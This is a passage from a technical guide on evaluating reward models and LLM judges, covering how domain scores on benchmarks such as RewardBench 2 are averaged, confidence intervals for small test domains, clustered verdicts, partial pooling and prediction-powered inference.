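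The implicit models handled new wording worse than the explicit models did. After training on mathematics, the implicit models did little better than guessing on mathematics solutions from another benchmark, while the explicit models were almost perfect. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained both types to prefer answers that agree with a statement, using four agreeing and four disagreeing handwritten answers. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were always right and the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

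The difference comes from how each type learns from an example. An explicit model raises its score for any answer whose internal representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. Answers with the same meaning as the chosen one tend to have similar representations, so their scores rise too. An implicit model learns by making the chosen answer's exact words more probable. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even though both express agreement.

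When the subject changed, by contrast, the implicit models trained on chat beat the explicit ones by 9.9 points on mathematics and code. They also scored higher there than on held-out chat, which suggests that the mathematics and code pairs were easier for them. The researchers don't know why the implicit models had the advantage. After training on mathematics, both types scored close to chance on chat and code, so neither type makes up for training data that is too narrow.

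This differs from the 2024 experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which explicit models won more than 90% of comparisons on data from other sources. Those experiments covered chat, instruction following and summaries, but not code or mathematical reasoning, where the implicit models later did better. The high win rate also came from small differences, since the implicit models' accuracy dropped by only 3% on average and 7% at most.

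Small differences in accuracy can still affect the policy. Lin and colleagues used each type of reward model to train a small chatbot for two more rounds. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Writing and reasoning tasks

The hardest task can depend on the type of reward model. *RMGAP*, the benchmark of varied preferences, has 1,097 items in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four answers in different styles, and the table shows how often each model picked the one that suits the request. Guessing would score 25%. Scalar models are discriminative ones.

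| Model | Type | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 56.1% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 53.4% | 49.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | Scalar | 42.7% | 38.3% | 34.8% | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | Generative | 53.4% | 43.3% | 48.8% | 51.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, probability of "yes" | Generative | 50.9% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% | 44.3% |
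| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Implicit | 32.4% | 31.2% | 29.4% | 31.3% | 31.1% |

When the models compared two answers at a time, writing was the weakest domain for 13 of the 14 generative set-ups, while reasoning was the weakest for six of the eight scalar models and both implicit ones. Of the three exceptions, one generative set-up and one scalar model did no better than guessing overall. The other scalar model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, was weakest on writing by less than a point.

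The best scalar model and the best generative model in the table have almost the same average score, but the generative model scores 6.8 points higher on reasoning and 1.9 points lower on writing.

The researchers suggest that generative models struggle with writing because the answers are long, averaging 1,454 tokens compared with 512 for reasoning. The scoring method could also be partly responsible. Some set-ups asked the model to grade each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Llama-3.1-8B judged only 30% of pairs correctly this way, below the 50% expected from guessing, so ties were probably common. Ties can't explain the whole pattern, because Qwen3-235B also did worst on writing when it had to rank the answers without ties.

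The researchers checked the mathematics and code answers in this benchmark for correctness, so the four answers should differ only in style. A low reasoning score therefore doesn't mean that a model fails to notice mistakes. The researchers suggest that derivations and code leave less room for differences in style, which makes the answers harder to tell apart. But this should affect generative models too, and most of them did better on reasoning than on writing.

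The comparison between scalar and generative models is also partly a comparison between base models, since most of the scalar models use Llama and ten of the 14 generative set-ups use Qwen. Comparing the two Qwen3-8B models in the table reduces this problem. The scalar version leads by 8.0 points on writing and only 2.7 on reasoning, so the pattern persists with a similar base. The pattern could still come from the scalar version's reward training rather than the way it produces a score.

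Generative models that rank all four answers can also be inconsistent when a request is reworded. *RMGAP* words each request in three ways. Qwen3-235B gave the same full ranking for all three wordings only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. Some of this inconsistency may come from answer order, because the researchers shuffled the answers before showing them to the ranking models.

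### Separating training domain, test domain and model type

A low score can come from the training domain, the test domain or the type of reward model. To separate these causes, a tester has to change one and hold the other two constant. The smallest complete design trains two types of model on each of two domains and tests all four models on both domains, which gives eight scores.

Suppose the domains are law and chemistry, and the chemistry scores are low. If only the models trained on law do badly, the developer probably needs chemistry training data. If all the models do badly, chemistry may be harder to judge or its reference labels may be unreliable. If only the process models do badly, the developer could switch to an outcome model or check the step labels.

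The two training sets need the same number of examples and the same source of labels, and all the models should start from the same language model. The single-subject training sets in *ContextPRM* differ in size, with 81 questions for history and 500 for physics. Lee and colleagues compare mathematics with the 14 subjects using training labels from different sources.

The tester should also look at the score for each domain before averaging them. After chat training, the explicit models in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* were 10.6 points better than the implicit ones on held-out chat and 9.9 points worse on mathematics and code. Averaging these differences gives the explicit models a 0.35-point advantage, which would suggest that the type of model hardly matters.

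## Combining domain scores without hiding a weak one

Every average of domain scores depends on how much weight each domain gets. A tester who divides the number of correct items by the total number of items has implicitly weighted each domain by the number of items it contains.

### Pooled and equal-weight averages

Suppose a test set has N items in k domains. Domain i has nᵢ items, and the reward model is right on a fraction aᵢ of them, so it gets nᵢaᵢ items right there. Adding up the correct items in all domains and dividing by N gives

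pooled average = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + wₖaₖ, where wᵢ = nᵢ/N

If the score in a domain with share w falls by D points and the other scores stay the same, the pooled average falls by w × D. In the OSReward test set by Sun and colleagues, a 20-point fall on Windows therefore lowers the average by only about 2 points. This makes a minimum pooled average a weak check on a small domain. A judge that was right on 95% of runs on the other three platforms and only 47% of Windows runs would still reach 90% overall.

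The equal-weight average of k domain scores is (a₁ + a₂ + ... + aₖ)/k. A fall of D points in any one domain lowers it by D/k, so with four platforms, a 20-point fall on Windows lowers it by 5 points. The pooled average, which weights each domain by its size, is higher than the equal-weight average when larger domains tend to have higher scores.

### A reversed ranking on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has six domains of very different sizes, and Malik and colleagues give them equal weight. The Factuality domain tests whether a reward model detects false statements. Precise instruction following uses requests such as "Answer without the letter u", and Focus tests whether the model gives a higher score to an answer that stays on topic.

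The table uses the 2025 results to compare QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a trained reward model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge. The last column gives the highest figure in each row among the 21 leading models in the published results. The pooled averages weight each domain's score by its size.

| Domain | Prompts | Share | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest of 21 models |
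|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 25.5% | 78.5 | 75.5 | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 8.6% | 37.2 | 61.9 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 9.8% | 70.0 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 24.1% | 95.8 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | 26.5% | 95.4 | 80.5 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | 5.5% | 83.2 | 81.1 | 90.6 |
| Equal-weight average | | | 76.7 | 79.5 | 84.1 |
| Pooled average | 1,865 | | 83.0 | 80.4 | 88.7 |

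Gemini leads QRM-Gemma by 2.8 points when the six domains are weighted equally but trails it by 2.6 points when all prompts are pooled. QRM-Gemma scores higher in four domains, including the three largest, which hold 76% of the prompts. Gemini's big leads are in precise instruction following and mathematics, which make up a third of the equal-weight average but only 18% of the pooled one.

Switching from equal weights to pooling keeps the top three of the 21 models the same, but moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from fifth place to fourteenth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from seventh to twentieth.

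Someone who relied on the pooled average could choose QRM-Gemma without learning that it picks the wrong answer on nearly two-thirds of the precise-instruction prompts. The original RewardBench would not have revealed this weakness either, since it has no domain for precise instructions. QRM-Gemma ranked third on that benchmark's leaderboard in September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

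Ties prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers, and the Ties score combines two checks instead of measuring plain accuracy. The first is that every right answer should score higher than every wrong one. The second is that the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose a reward model gives 5.0 to "red", 4.0 to "green" and 3.5 to "brown". It passes the first check but fails the second, because "green" scores only 0.5 above "brown" while "red" scores 1.0 above "green".

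An average that includes Ties is not strictly a percentage of correct choices. Excluding Ties makes little difference here. QRM-Gemma still trails with equal domain weights (75.4 to 79.2) and still leads in the pooled average (83.0 to 80.4).

### Published totals that aren't comparable

Papers that report a RewardBench 2 total don't always average the same things. *VERA* (2026) scores Ties as an ordinary choice of one answer instead of using the benchmark's Ties score. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other five domains to develop its method. That leaves only 60 precise-instruction prompts for testing. Removing the same number from every domain shrinks small domains proportionally more, so this domain's share of the prompts falls from 9.1% to 4.8%.

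*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 92.1% on pairs, an easier format than the usual best-of-4. That score is well above anything in the 2025 results, but it could correspond to anything from 76% to 92% on best-of-4, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3.2 is the leader.

Under the standard scoring, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest total in the 2025 table, at 84.1. An experimental version trained on more data reached 86.5. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0 for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B that can open scoring guides, checklists and code checkers when it needs them. The same model scored 81.1 without these resources and 86.0 when it also had materials specific to each test item.

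A rise in a six-domain average from 81.1 to 85.0 could come from a gain of 3.9 points in every domain or 23.4 points in just one, and the average doesn't show which. Even a Skywork model that averaged 86.5 was right on only 68% of the precise-instruction prompts.

### The case against each way of combining scores

With equal weights, a small domain affects the average as much as a large one, but each of its items also counts for more. One precise-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. If the benchmark had a seventh domain with only 12 items, a single error in it would lower the equal-weight average by 1.2 points, which is the gap between eighth and thirteenth place in the 2025 results.

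The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the data. Suppose someone splits Safety and Focus into two domains each, and each model scores the same on both halves as it did on the whole. QRM-Gemma's equal-weight average becomes 81.4 and Gemini's 80.7, which reverses their order. The pooled average would stay the same however the data were divided.

Equal weights can still hide a serious failure. In *VERA*, updating an 8-billion-parameter judge on general judgments and Arena preferences lowered its Safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 81.4% to 50.4%. A 31-point drop in one domain lowers an equal-weight average over six domains by 5.2 points, and gains of 6.2 points in each of the other five would cancel it.

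A more practical option is to weight each domain by its share of real use, which shows how often a particular group of users will encounter errors. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of RewardBench 2, similarly argues in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that users should evaluate models on the dimensions that matter to them instead of using a single score for everyone. If the other domains keep their relative sizes, QRM-Gemma beats Gemini as long as precise instructions and mathematics together make up less than about 27% of use. A company whose customers mostly ask for text in strict formats should therefore prefer Gemini to QRM-Gemma.

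The shares may be unknown, though, and they can change after a product launches. They also don't reflect how much harm errors do. If 1% of requests are about drug doses, a reward model that gets all of them wrong loses at most one point from its weighted average. A developer can multiply each share by the estimated harm per error, but the estimates are uncertain and easy to adjust until a favoured model wins. Fixing the weights before looking at the scores prevents this.

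**The worst-domain score** prevents a strong domain from compensating for a weak one. But on RewardBench 2, each of the 21 models scores lowest on precise instruction following, so ranking them by worst domain uses only 160 prompts and ignores the other 1,705. Gemini 2.5 Flash then places third, ahead of the judge LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, although Gemini scores 19.8 points lower on factuality.

A low score may also mean that the domain is hard for every model. Comparing each score with the highest one in the table helps distinguish a weak model from a hard domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest score is in precise instruction following, where it is only 4.4 points behind the best model. On Focus it is 17.9 points behind, so a better judge would help most there. This comparison depends on which models are in the table, and a domain where all of them score poorly would not stand out.

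Chance also lowers the worst-domain score. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of six domains with 100 items apiece, its lowest measured score would average about 75%.

**Spread**, the gap between a model's highest and lowest domain scores, measures how uneven the scores are. It is 58.6 points for QRM-Gemma and 27.9 for Gemini. Spread is useful only alongside the scores themselves, because a model that is right half the time in every domain has a spread of zero, and improving a model's best domain increases its spread.

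**Minimum thresholds** suit cases where failure in one domain would rule a model out. Requiring at least 50% in every RewardBench 2 domain would exclude QRM-Gemma and leave seven of the 21 models. One of the seven, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores exactly 50.0% on precise instructions, or 80 of 160 prompts, so one more error would exclude it. The same cut-off can be too strict for a hard domain and too lenient for an easy one. A threshold makes more sense if it is based on what the application requires, such as the maximum error rate acceptable for a safety filter.

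**A full table of domain scores** hides the least, but it doesn't rank two models that each win in some domains. Publishing results for individual items lets readers apply their own weights. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database provides these results for 1,824 RewardBench 2 items and 188 tested systems.

For most purposes, a report should start with the full table of domain scores, including the number of items per domain, and one total with its weights stated. Thresholds are worth adding for the few domains where failure would be unacceptable, and the tester should set them before seeing any results.

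### Measuring how well a total represents its parts

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number for how representative a benchmark's total is. Their measure, HARMONY, starts with the pooled average μ and gives each domain a factor that shrinks as its score gets further from μ:

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

The bandwidth b sets how quickly the factor shrinks. It is 1.4826 times the median distance between the domain scores and their own median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points. Multiplying each domain's share by its factor, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives

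pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + ... + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY is the entropy of these values, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, divided by its maximum:

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + ... + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

It ranges from 0, when one domain holds all the weight, to 1, when the weight is spread evenly.

The researchers calculated HARMONY for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. These were ordinary language models answering questions, so the study doesn't directly test reward models. An algorithm grouped questions on which a model produced similar probabilities, instead of using existing subject labels. The researchers checked this method on a synthetic benchmark with four known subjects and on high-school subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test. In both cases, the resulting HARMONY values correlated strongly with the true ones.

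Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed overly similar questions to make the benchmarks more balanced. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They conclude that total scores are more fragile on benchmarks with low HARMONY. However, they deliberately removed more questions from those benchmarks, which could by itself cause larger shifts. They separately analyze sensitivity to the amount removed.

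HARMONY also works with fixed domains, so it can be calculated for the two models in the RewardBench 2 table:

| | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 83.0 | 80.4 |
| Bandwidth, in points | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| Distance of the lowest domain below the pooled average | 45.8 | 18.5 |
| HARMONY | 0.82 | 0.79 |

By this measure, QRM-Gemma's total is slightly more representative than Gemini's, even though its weakest domain is much further below the total. This happens because QRM-Gemma's scores vary more, which makes the bandwidth b larger and moderate differences count for less. Precise instruction following gets well under 1% of the weight for both models. If QRM-Gemma got every prompt in that domain wrong, its HARMONY would still be 0.82.

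Unequal domain sizes cause a second problem. A model with the same score in all six domains would have a HARMONY of 0.92 here, even though its total would represent every domain perfectly.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues designed the measure to describe how performance is distributed across domains, and they distinguish it from variance, which measures the size of the differences. They recommend reporting it alongside accuracy and say it doesn't measure overall benchmark quality. They mainly average it over many models to compare benchmarks, and it may be more informative for that purpose. When checking one reward model for a weak domain, the lowest score and its distance from the total are much easier to interpret.

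### Each domain score is also an average

Even the full table combines different cases within each row. In RewardBench 2's Safety domain, each prompt has one answer that declines to comply and three that comply. A reward model that preferred any refusal to any helpful answer could do very well there, so a score of 95.8 is little evidence of whether a model is excessively cautious.

A domain score can also look good because one verdict is much more common than the other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges gave the same verdict on the same answer in six languages. GPT-4o mini answered 300 questions that asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 about violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers translated the questions and answers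 into five other languages with Google Translate, and six judges assessed each answer on six yes-or-no criteria.

The table covers one criterion, whether the answer was safe. Raw agreement is how often a judge's verdicts matched across languages. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. It is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from random labelling, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

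| Judge | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 98.67% | 0.09 | 94.62% | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.75% | 0.29 | 95.47% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.07% | 0.51 | 97.39% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.25% | 0.46 | 94.67% | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04% | 0.58 | 93.82% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | undefined | 84.61% | 0.50 |

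Four of the six judges were more consistent on advice than on violence when measured by raw agreement, but all five judges with an alpha value in both columns were more consistent on violence when measured by alpha. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest raw agreement on advice and the highest alpha.

For example, if Command-A's raw agreement is the average over pairs of languages, its alpha of 0.09 implies that the judge gave the same verdict about 99.3% of the time. Random labels in the same proportions would match almost as often, 98.5% of the time.

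The low alpha doesn't prove that Command-A is a poor judge either. Its rarer verdict appears about 13 times in 1,800, so a few changes could move alpha a lot. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that alpha becomes unstable when one label dominates. Perhaps nearly all the answers were safe. The study has no reference labels, so it measures only consistency, and a judge could be consistently wrong. A test of accuracy would need more examples of clearly unsafe advice, with separate scores for the safe and unsafe answers.

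The judges also seem to apply different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. A single agreement rate for "safety" would combine that disagreement about the rule with mistakes in applying it.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested reward models on StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. The table shows their published log-odds for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, converted to percentages. A model with no preference would score 50%.

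| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Model preferred the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Pooled average | 2,123 | 49% |

The total looks neutral even though the model leaned toward stereotypes about gender and profession and away from those about race. The religion figure is uncertain because it depends on only 78 pairs. Weighting the domains equally would also give 49%, so changing the weights doesn't help here. The average distance from 50% does reveal the problem, at about 8 points.

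A reward model that avoids stereotypes may still have poor judgment. InternLM2-7B-Reward had the strongest overall preference for anti-stereotypes among the five models studied closely, but it also ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, that share fell to 13%, and the overall preference for anti-stereotypes disappeared.

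A model's rank on a general benchmark predicts some of these biases but not others. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to avoid stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52) more. The correlation for gender was −0.37 and not statistically significant. The positive correlations came mostly from differences between base-model families and vanished within families, so choosing a higher-ranked model from the same family may not reduce bias at all.

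Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B showed almost no overall preference between male and female pronouns on Winogender, a set of sentences about occupations. On StereoSet, it chose the stereotypical continuation in about two-thirds of the gender pairs, the highest share among the five models. Someone who ran only Winogender could report a gender-bias score near zero.

In the same study, one low score came from the test itself. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B averaged 70% on ETHICS, a set of moral judgments, with 98% on questions about virtue and 42% on utilitarian questions about which situation is more pleasant. The prompt did not include a request for a pleasant situation. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added one, accuracy on the standard utilitarian questions rose from 42% to 69%. On properly matched questions about everyday morality, clearer instructions raised accuracy from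 39% to more than 99%. Before collecting training data for a weak part of a domain, a tester should check that the prompt specifies the quality the labels measure.

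## Measuring a small domain reliably

A domain score can also be low by chance, especially if the domain is small. The test items are a sample of those the domain could contain, and a few unusually hard ones can lower the score by several points. The tester needs to estimate how far the measured score could be from the true accuracy, which is the accuracy over all items the domain could contain.

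### The margin of error for one domain

If a reward model is right on a fraction p of n independent items, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Across many repeated samples, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 37.2% on the 160 precise-instruction prompts in RewardBench 2. The formula gives a margin of 7.5 points, so the interval runs from 29.7% to 44.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.9% is far above that range, so its lead in this domain is almost certainly real. But the reward model that scored 50.0% could have a true accuracy from about 42% to 58%, so 160 prompts are too few to tell whether it meets a 50% threshold.

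Solving the formula for n gives the number of items needed for a margin of m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

When accuracy on a domain is near 80%, measuring it with a margin of error of 5 points takes about 246 runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many. For success recall, only true successes count toward the sample size. If 74 of the 246 runs are successes, a success recall of 80% has a margin of error of 9 points.

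The interval formula relies on a normal approximation that fails for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test sets with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst when the true accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If it is 99%, a sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and the interval then includes only 100%.

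Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table applies both formulas to a domain of 20 items. The first two rows are GLM-4.5V's results on the VLC media player runs in *CUARewardBench*, with the stricter and the looser prompt.

| Correct | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
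|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 44% to 86% | 43% to 82% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for 15 to 100 items. Both papers warn against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test items many times, because they are usually too narrow in small samples. For comparing two models on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations a simpler formula by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases.

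### Several verdicts on the same question

All these formulas assume independent items. Verdicts on the same question, such as those on RMB pairs that share a prompt, aren't independent, so the interval should be wider.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. This gave 1,800 usable verdicts, but on only 180 answers to 13 questions. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts. Treating the verdicts as independent would give an interval of 3.7% to 5.7% for this error rate. Zhu resampled whole questions instead of single verdicts and got 2.6% to 6.9%, more than twice as wide.

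Even a weak correlation can have this effect. With m verdicts per question and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent verdicts. Here m is about 138, so a correlation of 0.03 would be enough to explain the wider interval.

Thirteen questions is a small number to resample, so even Zhu's interval may be too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard correction for clustered questions also gave intervals that were too narrow with little data. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave the right coverage, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from that same model.

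Zhu recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, with both intervals clustered by question. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer (interval 5.5% to 15.5%) but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Unusable outputs can also be concentrated in a few questions. All 30 answers without usable verdicts belonged to three questions, and two of those dropped out of the results entirely.

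### Why the lowest domain looks worse than it is

Chance lowers the worst-domain score more when there are more domains. Suppose the earlier example had 14 domains instead of six, again with 100 test items each, and the reward model's true accuracy was 80% in every domain. Each measured score would have a standard deviation of 4 points due to chance. The lowest of 14 scores is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-domain score would be about 73%. With 50 items per domain, it would be about 70%.

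A developer who then collects training data for the lowest-scoring domain and retests the model on new items from that domain should expect a gain of about seven points even if the new data had no effect.

Testing many domains also produces false alarms. If the tester checks whether each of the 14 scores differs from 80%, with a 5% chance of error per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The Šidák correction reduces this to 5% by lowering each test's error rate to 1 − 0.95^(1/14), or 0.37%. The margin for a domain of 100 items then grows from 7.8 to 11.6 points, so a weak domain has to score below about 68% to differ detectably from 80%.

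This correction suits separate domains, because their items are different and chance affects each score independently. When a tester compares several judges on the same items, the results tend to rise and fall together, which makes simple corrections too cautious. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for such comparisons because it accounts for this correlation, but only with at least 30 items.

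Correcting for many comparisons makes real differences harder to detect in small samples. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer compares eight prompts for sorting support tickets, which makes 28 pairs. With 20 tickets, at least one of the corrected bootstrap intervals failed to contain the true difference about 90% of the time. This happened 0.6% of the time with the recommended intervals, but they ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of samples, compared with 97% when there were 80 tickets.

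Retesting is often a better use of effort than correcting the first result. The tester uses the first round only to choose a suspect domain, then scores fresh items from that domain alone. This is a single test, so it needs no correction, and the selection doesn't bias the new score. If the suspect domain scores 73% again on 246 fresh items, the interval is about 67% to 79%, which excludes 80%. Averaging the two rounds would bring back part of the bias.

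### Partial pooling

If fresh items aren't available, the tester can improve the estimate by using information from the other domains. Partial pooling combines a domain's own score with the overall average and gives the domain's score more weight when it has more items. The clustered model that Bowyer and colleagues use to put an interval on an overall score can also do this. If μ is the overall accuracy and a domain has k correct answers out of n, its estimate is

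(k + dμ)/(n + d)

Using the formula is equivalent to adding d items to each domain, answered correctly at the average rate. The value of d depends on how much the domains truly differ. Suppose the overall accuracy is 80% and the scores of domains with 100 items each have a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the true spread is √(7.4² − 4²), or about 6.2 points, and d is about 40.

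A domain with 73 correct answers out of 100 then gets an estimate of (73 + 32)/140, or 75%. A domain with 13 out of 20 gets (13 + 32)/60, which is also 75%. The second domain has a lower raw score, 65% compared with 73%, but that score is based on fewer answers, so the estimate moves further from it.

Partial pooling can hide the failures a tester is looking for. If a reward model gets 8 of 20 items right in a domain, its estimated accuracy there would be 67%, even if its true accuracy is 40%. The method also assumes there is no reason in advance to expect the domain to differ from the others, which is doubtful if the reward model had no training data from it. The estimates are useful for deciding which domain to retest first, but the report should still give the raw score and its interval.

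### Which differences hold in AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges improve when they can use tools, for example to open the files an agent changed. The benchmark has 516 runs of 155 tasks in seven subdomains. The table shows 95% intervals for F1 from three repetitions of each test.

| Subdomain | Runs | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
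|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 60.7–61.0 | 59.9–72.0 | 62.8–64.5 | 71.0–74.0 |
| Deep search | 156 | 66.2–70.7 | 74.9–76.5 | 61.2–64.6 | 81.0–83.3 |
| File system | 129 | 58.0–62.8 | 60.4–74.7 | 50.8–69.9 | 71.5–73.7 |
| Postgres database | 100 | 64.0–67.0 | 62.2–72.5 | 62.3–70.3 | 70.5–75.0 |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 32.6–57.5 | 73.5–79.0 | 42.1–74.7 | 67.3–99.0 |
| Word | 24 | 39.9–56.9 | 60.3–84.2 | 44.9–94.6 | 63.9–93.4 |
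| Excel | 38 | 57.9–70.8 | 77.6–86.1 | 65.8–74.5 | 63.7–95.7 |

The average score rose with tools in all 14 comparisons, but only eight have intervals that don't overlap. Two of these are in deep search, one for each judge. The other three for GPT-5 mini are in the office programs, and the other three for DeepSeek are in wide search, the file system and Postgres. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that tools help these two judges in general than of where tools help most.

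Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is reliable, so checking for overlap is a strict test. DeepSeek gained 24.8 points on PowerPoint, and an interval for that gain, based on the same three repetitions, runs from about 10 to 39 points, which excludes zero.

More importantly, the intervals cover only the variation between repetitions on the same runs. GPT-5 mini's interval for wide search without tools is just 0.3 points wide, but the score comes from nine tasks, and a different nine could give a very different score. On Word, GPT-5 mini with tools has a published margin of 12 points. If its 24 runs are treated as independent, the choice of runs alone would give a margin of roughly 20 points. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval based on the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts, which includes this source of error.

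### Making a few human labels go further

The simplest way to get more from a labelling budget is stratified sampling, which sets the number of labels for each domain in advance. Suppose a tester can pay for 200 labels and 10% of runs are on Windows. A random sample would include about 20 Windows runs, which gives a margin of error of 17.5 points if accuracy is near 80%. Reserving 50 labels for Windows reduces this to 11 points. If the tester then reweights the results to match the real share of Windows runs, the margin for overall accuracy grows only from 5.5 to 5.9 points.

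Prediction-powered inference adds cheap machine labels and uses a few human ones to correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to get valid intervals without assuming anything about the machine's accuracy. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate for an average as

λ × (mean machine label on the unlabelled items) + mean over the human-labelled items of (human label − λ × machine label)

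Suppose a tester wants to know a reward model's accuracy on 1,000 Windows runs. A stronger judge marks every reward-model verdict as right or wrong, and people do the same for 50 randomly chosen runs. On the other 950, the judge marks 90% of the verdicts as right. On those 50 runs, the judge marks 88% as right and people mark 78%, so the judge overstates accuracy by ten points. With λ = 1, the formula subtracts those ten points from the 90%, giving an estimate of 90 + (78 − 88), or 80%.

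The weight λ controls how much the machine labels count, and when λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) added a way to choose λ from the data, because inaccurate machine labels could make the original method's confidence intervals wider than those from human labels alone.

Arawjo uses the following formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = L / [1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)]

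If 50 of 1,000 items have human labels and the squared correlation between human and machine labels (ρ²) is 0.4, adding the machine labels gives about the same precision as 81 human labels alone. Near 80% accuracy, this reduces the margin of error from 11 to 9 percentage points. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the machine judge if it is below 0.2.

The method helps most when a domain has many items but few labels. If the domain has only 60 items and people label 30, the same judge raises the effective number of labels from 30 to only 37.5. Each domain also needs its own correction, because a judge that scores ten points too high on Windows may be accurate on the web. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum, and warns against tuning the judge on those items.

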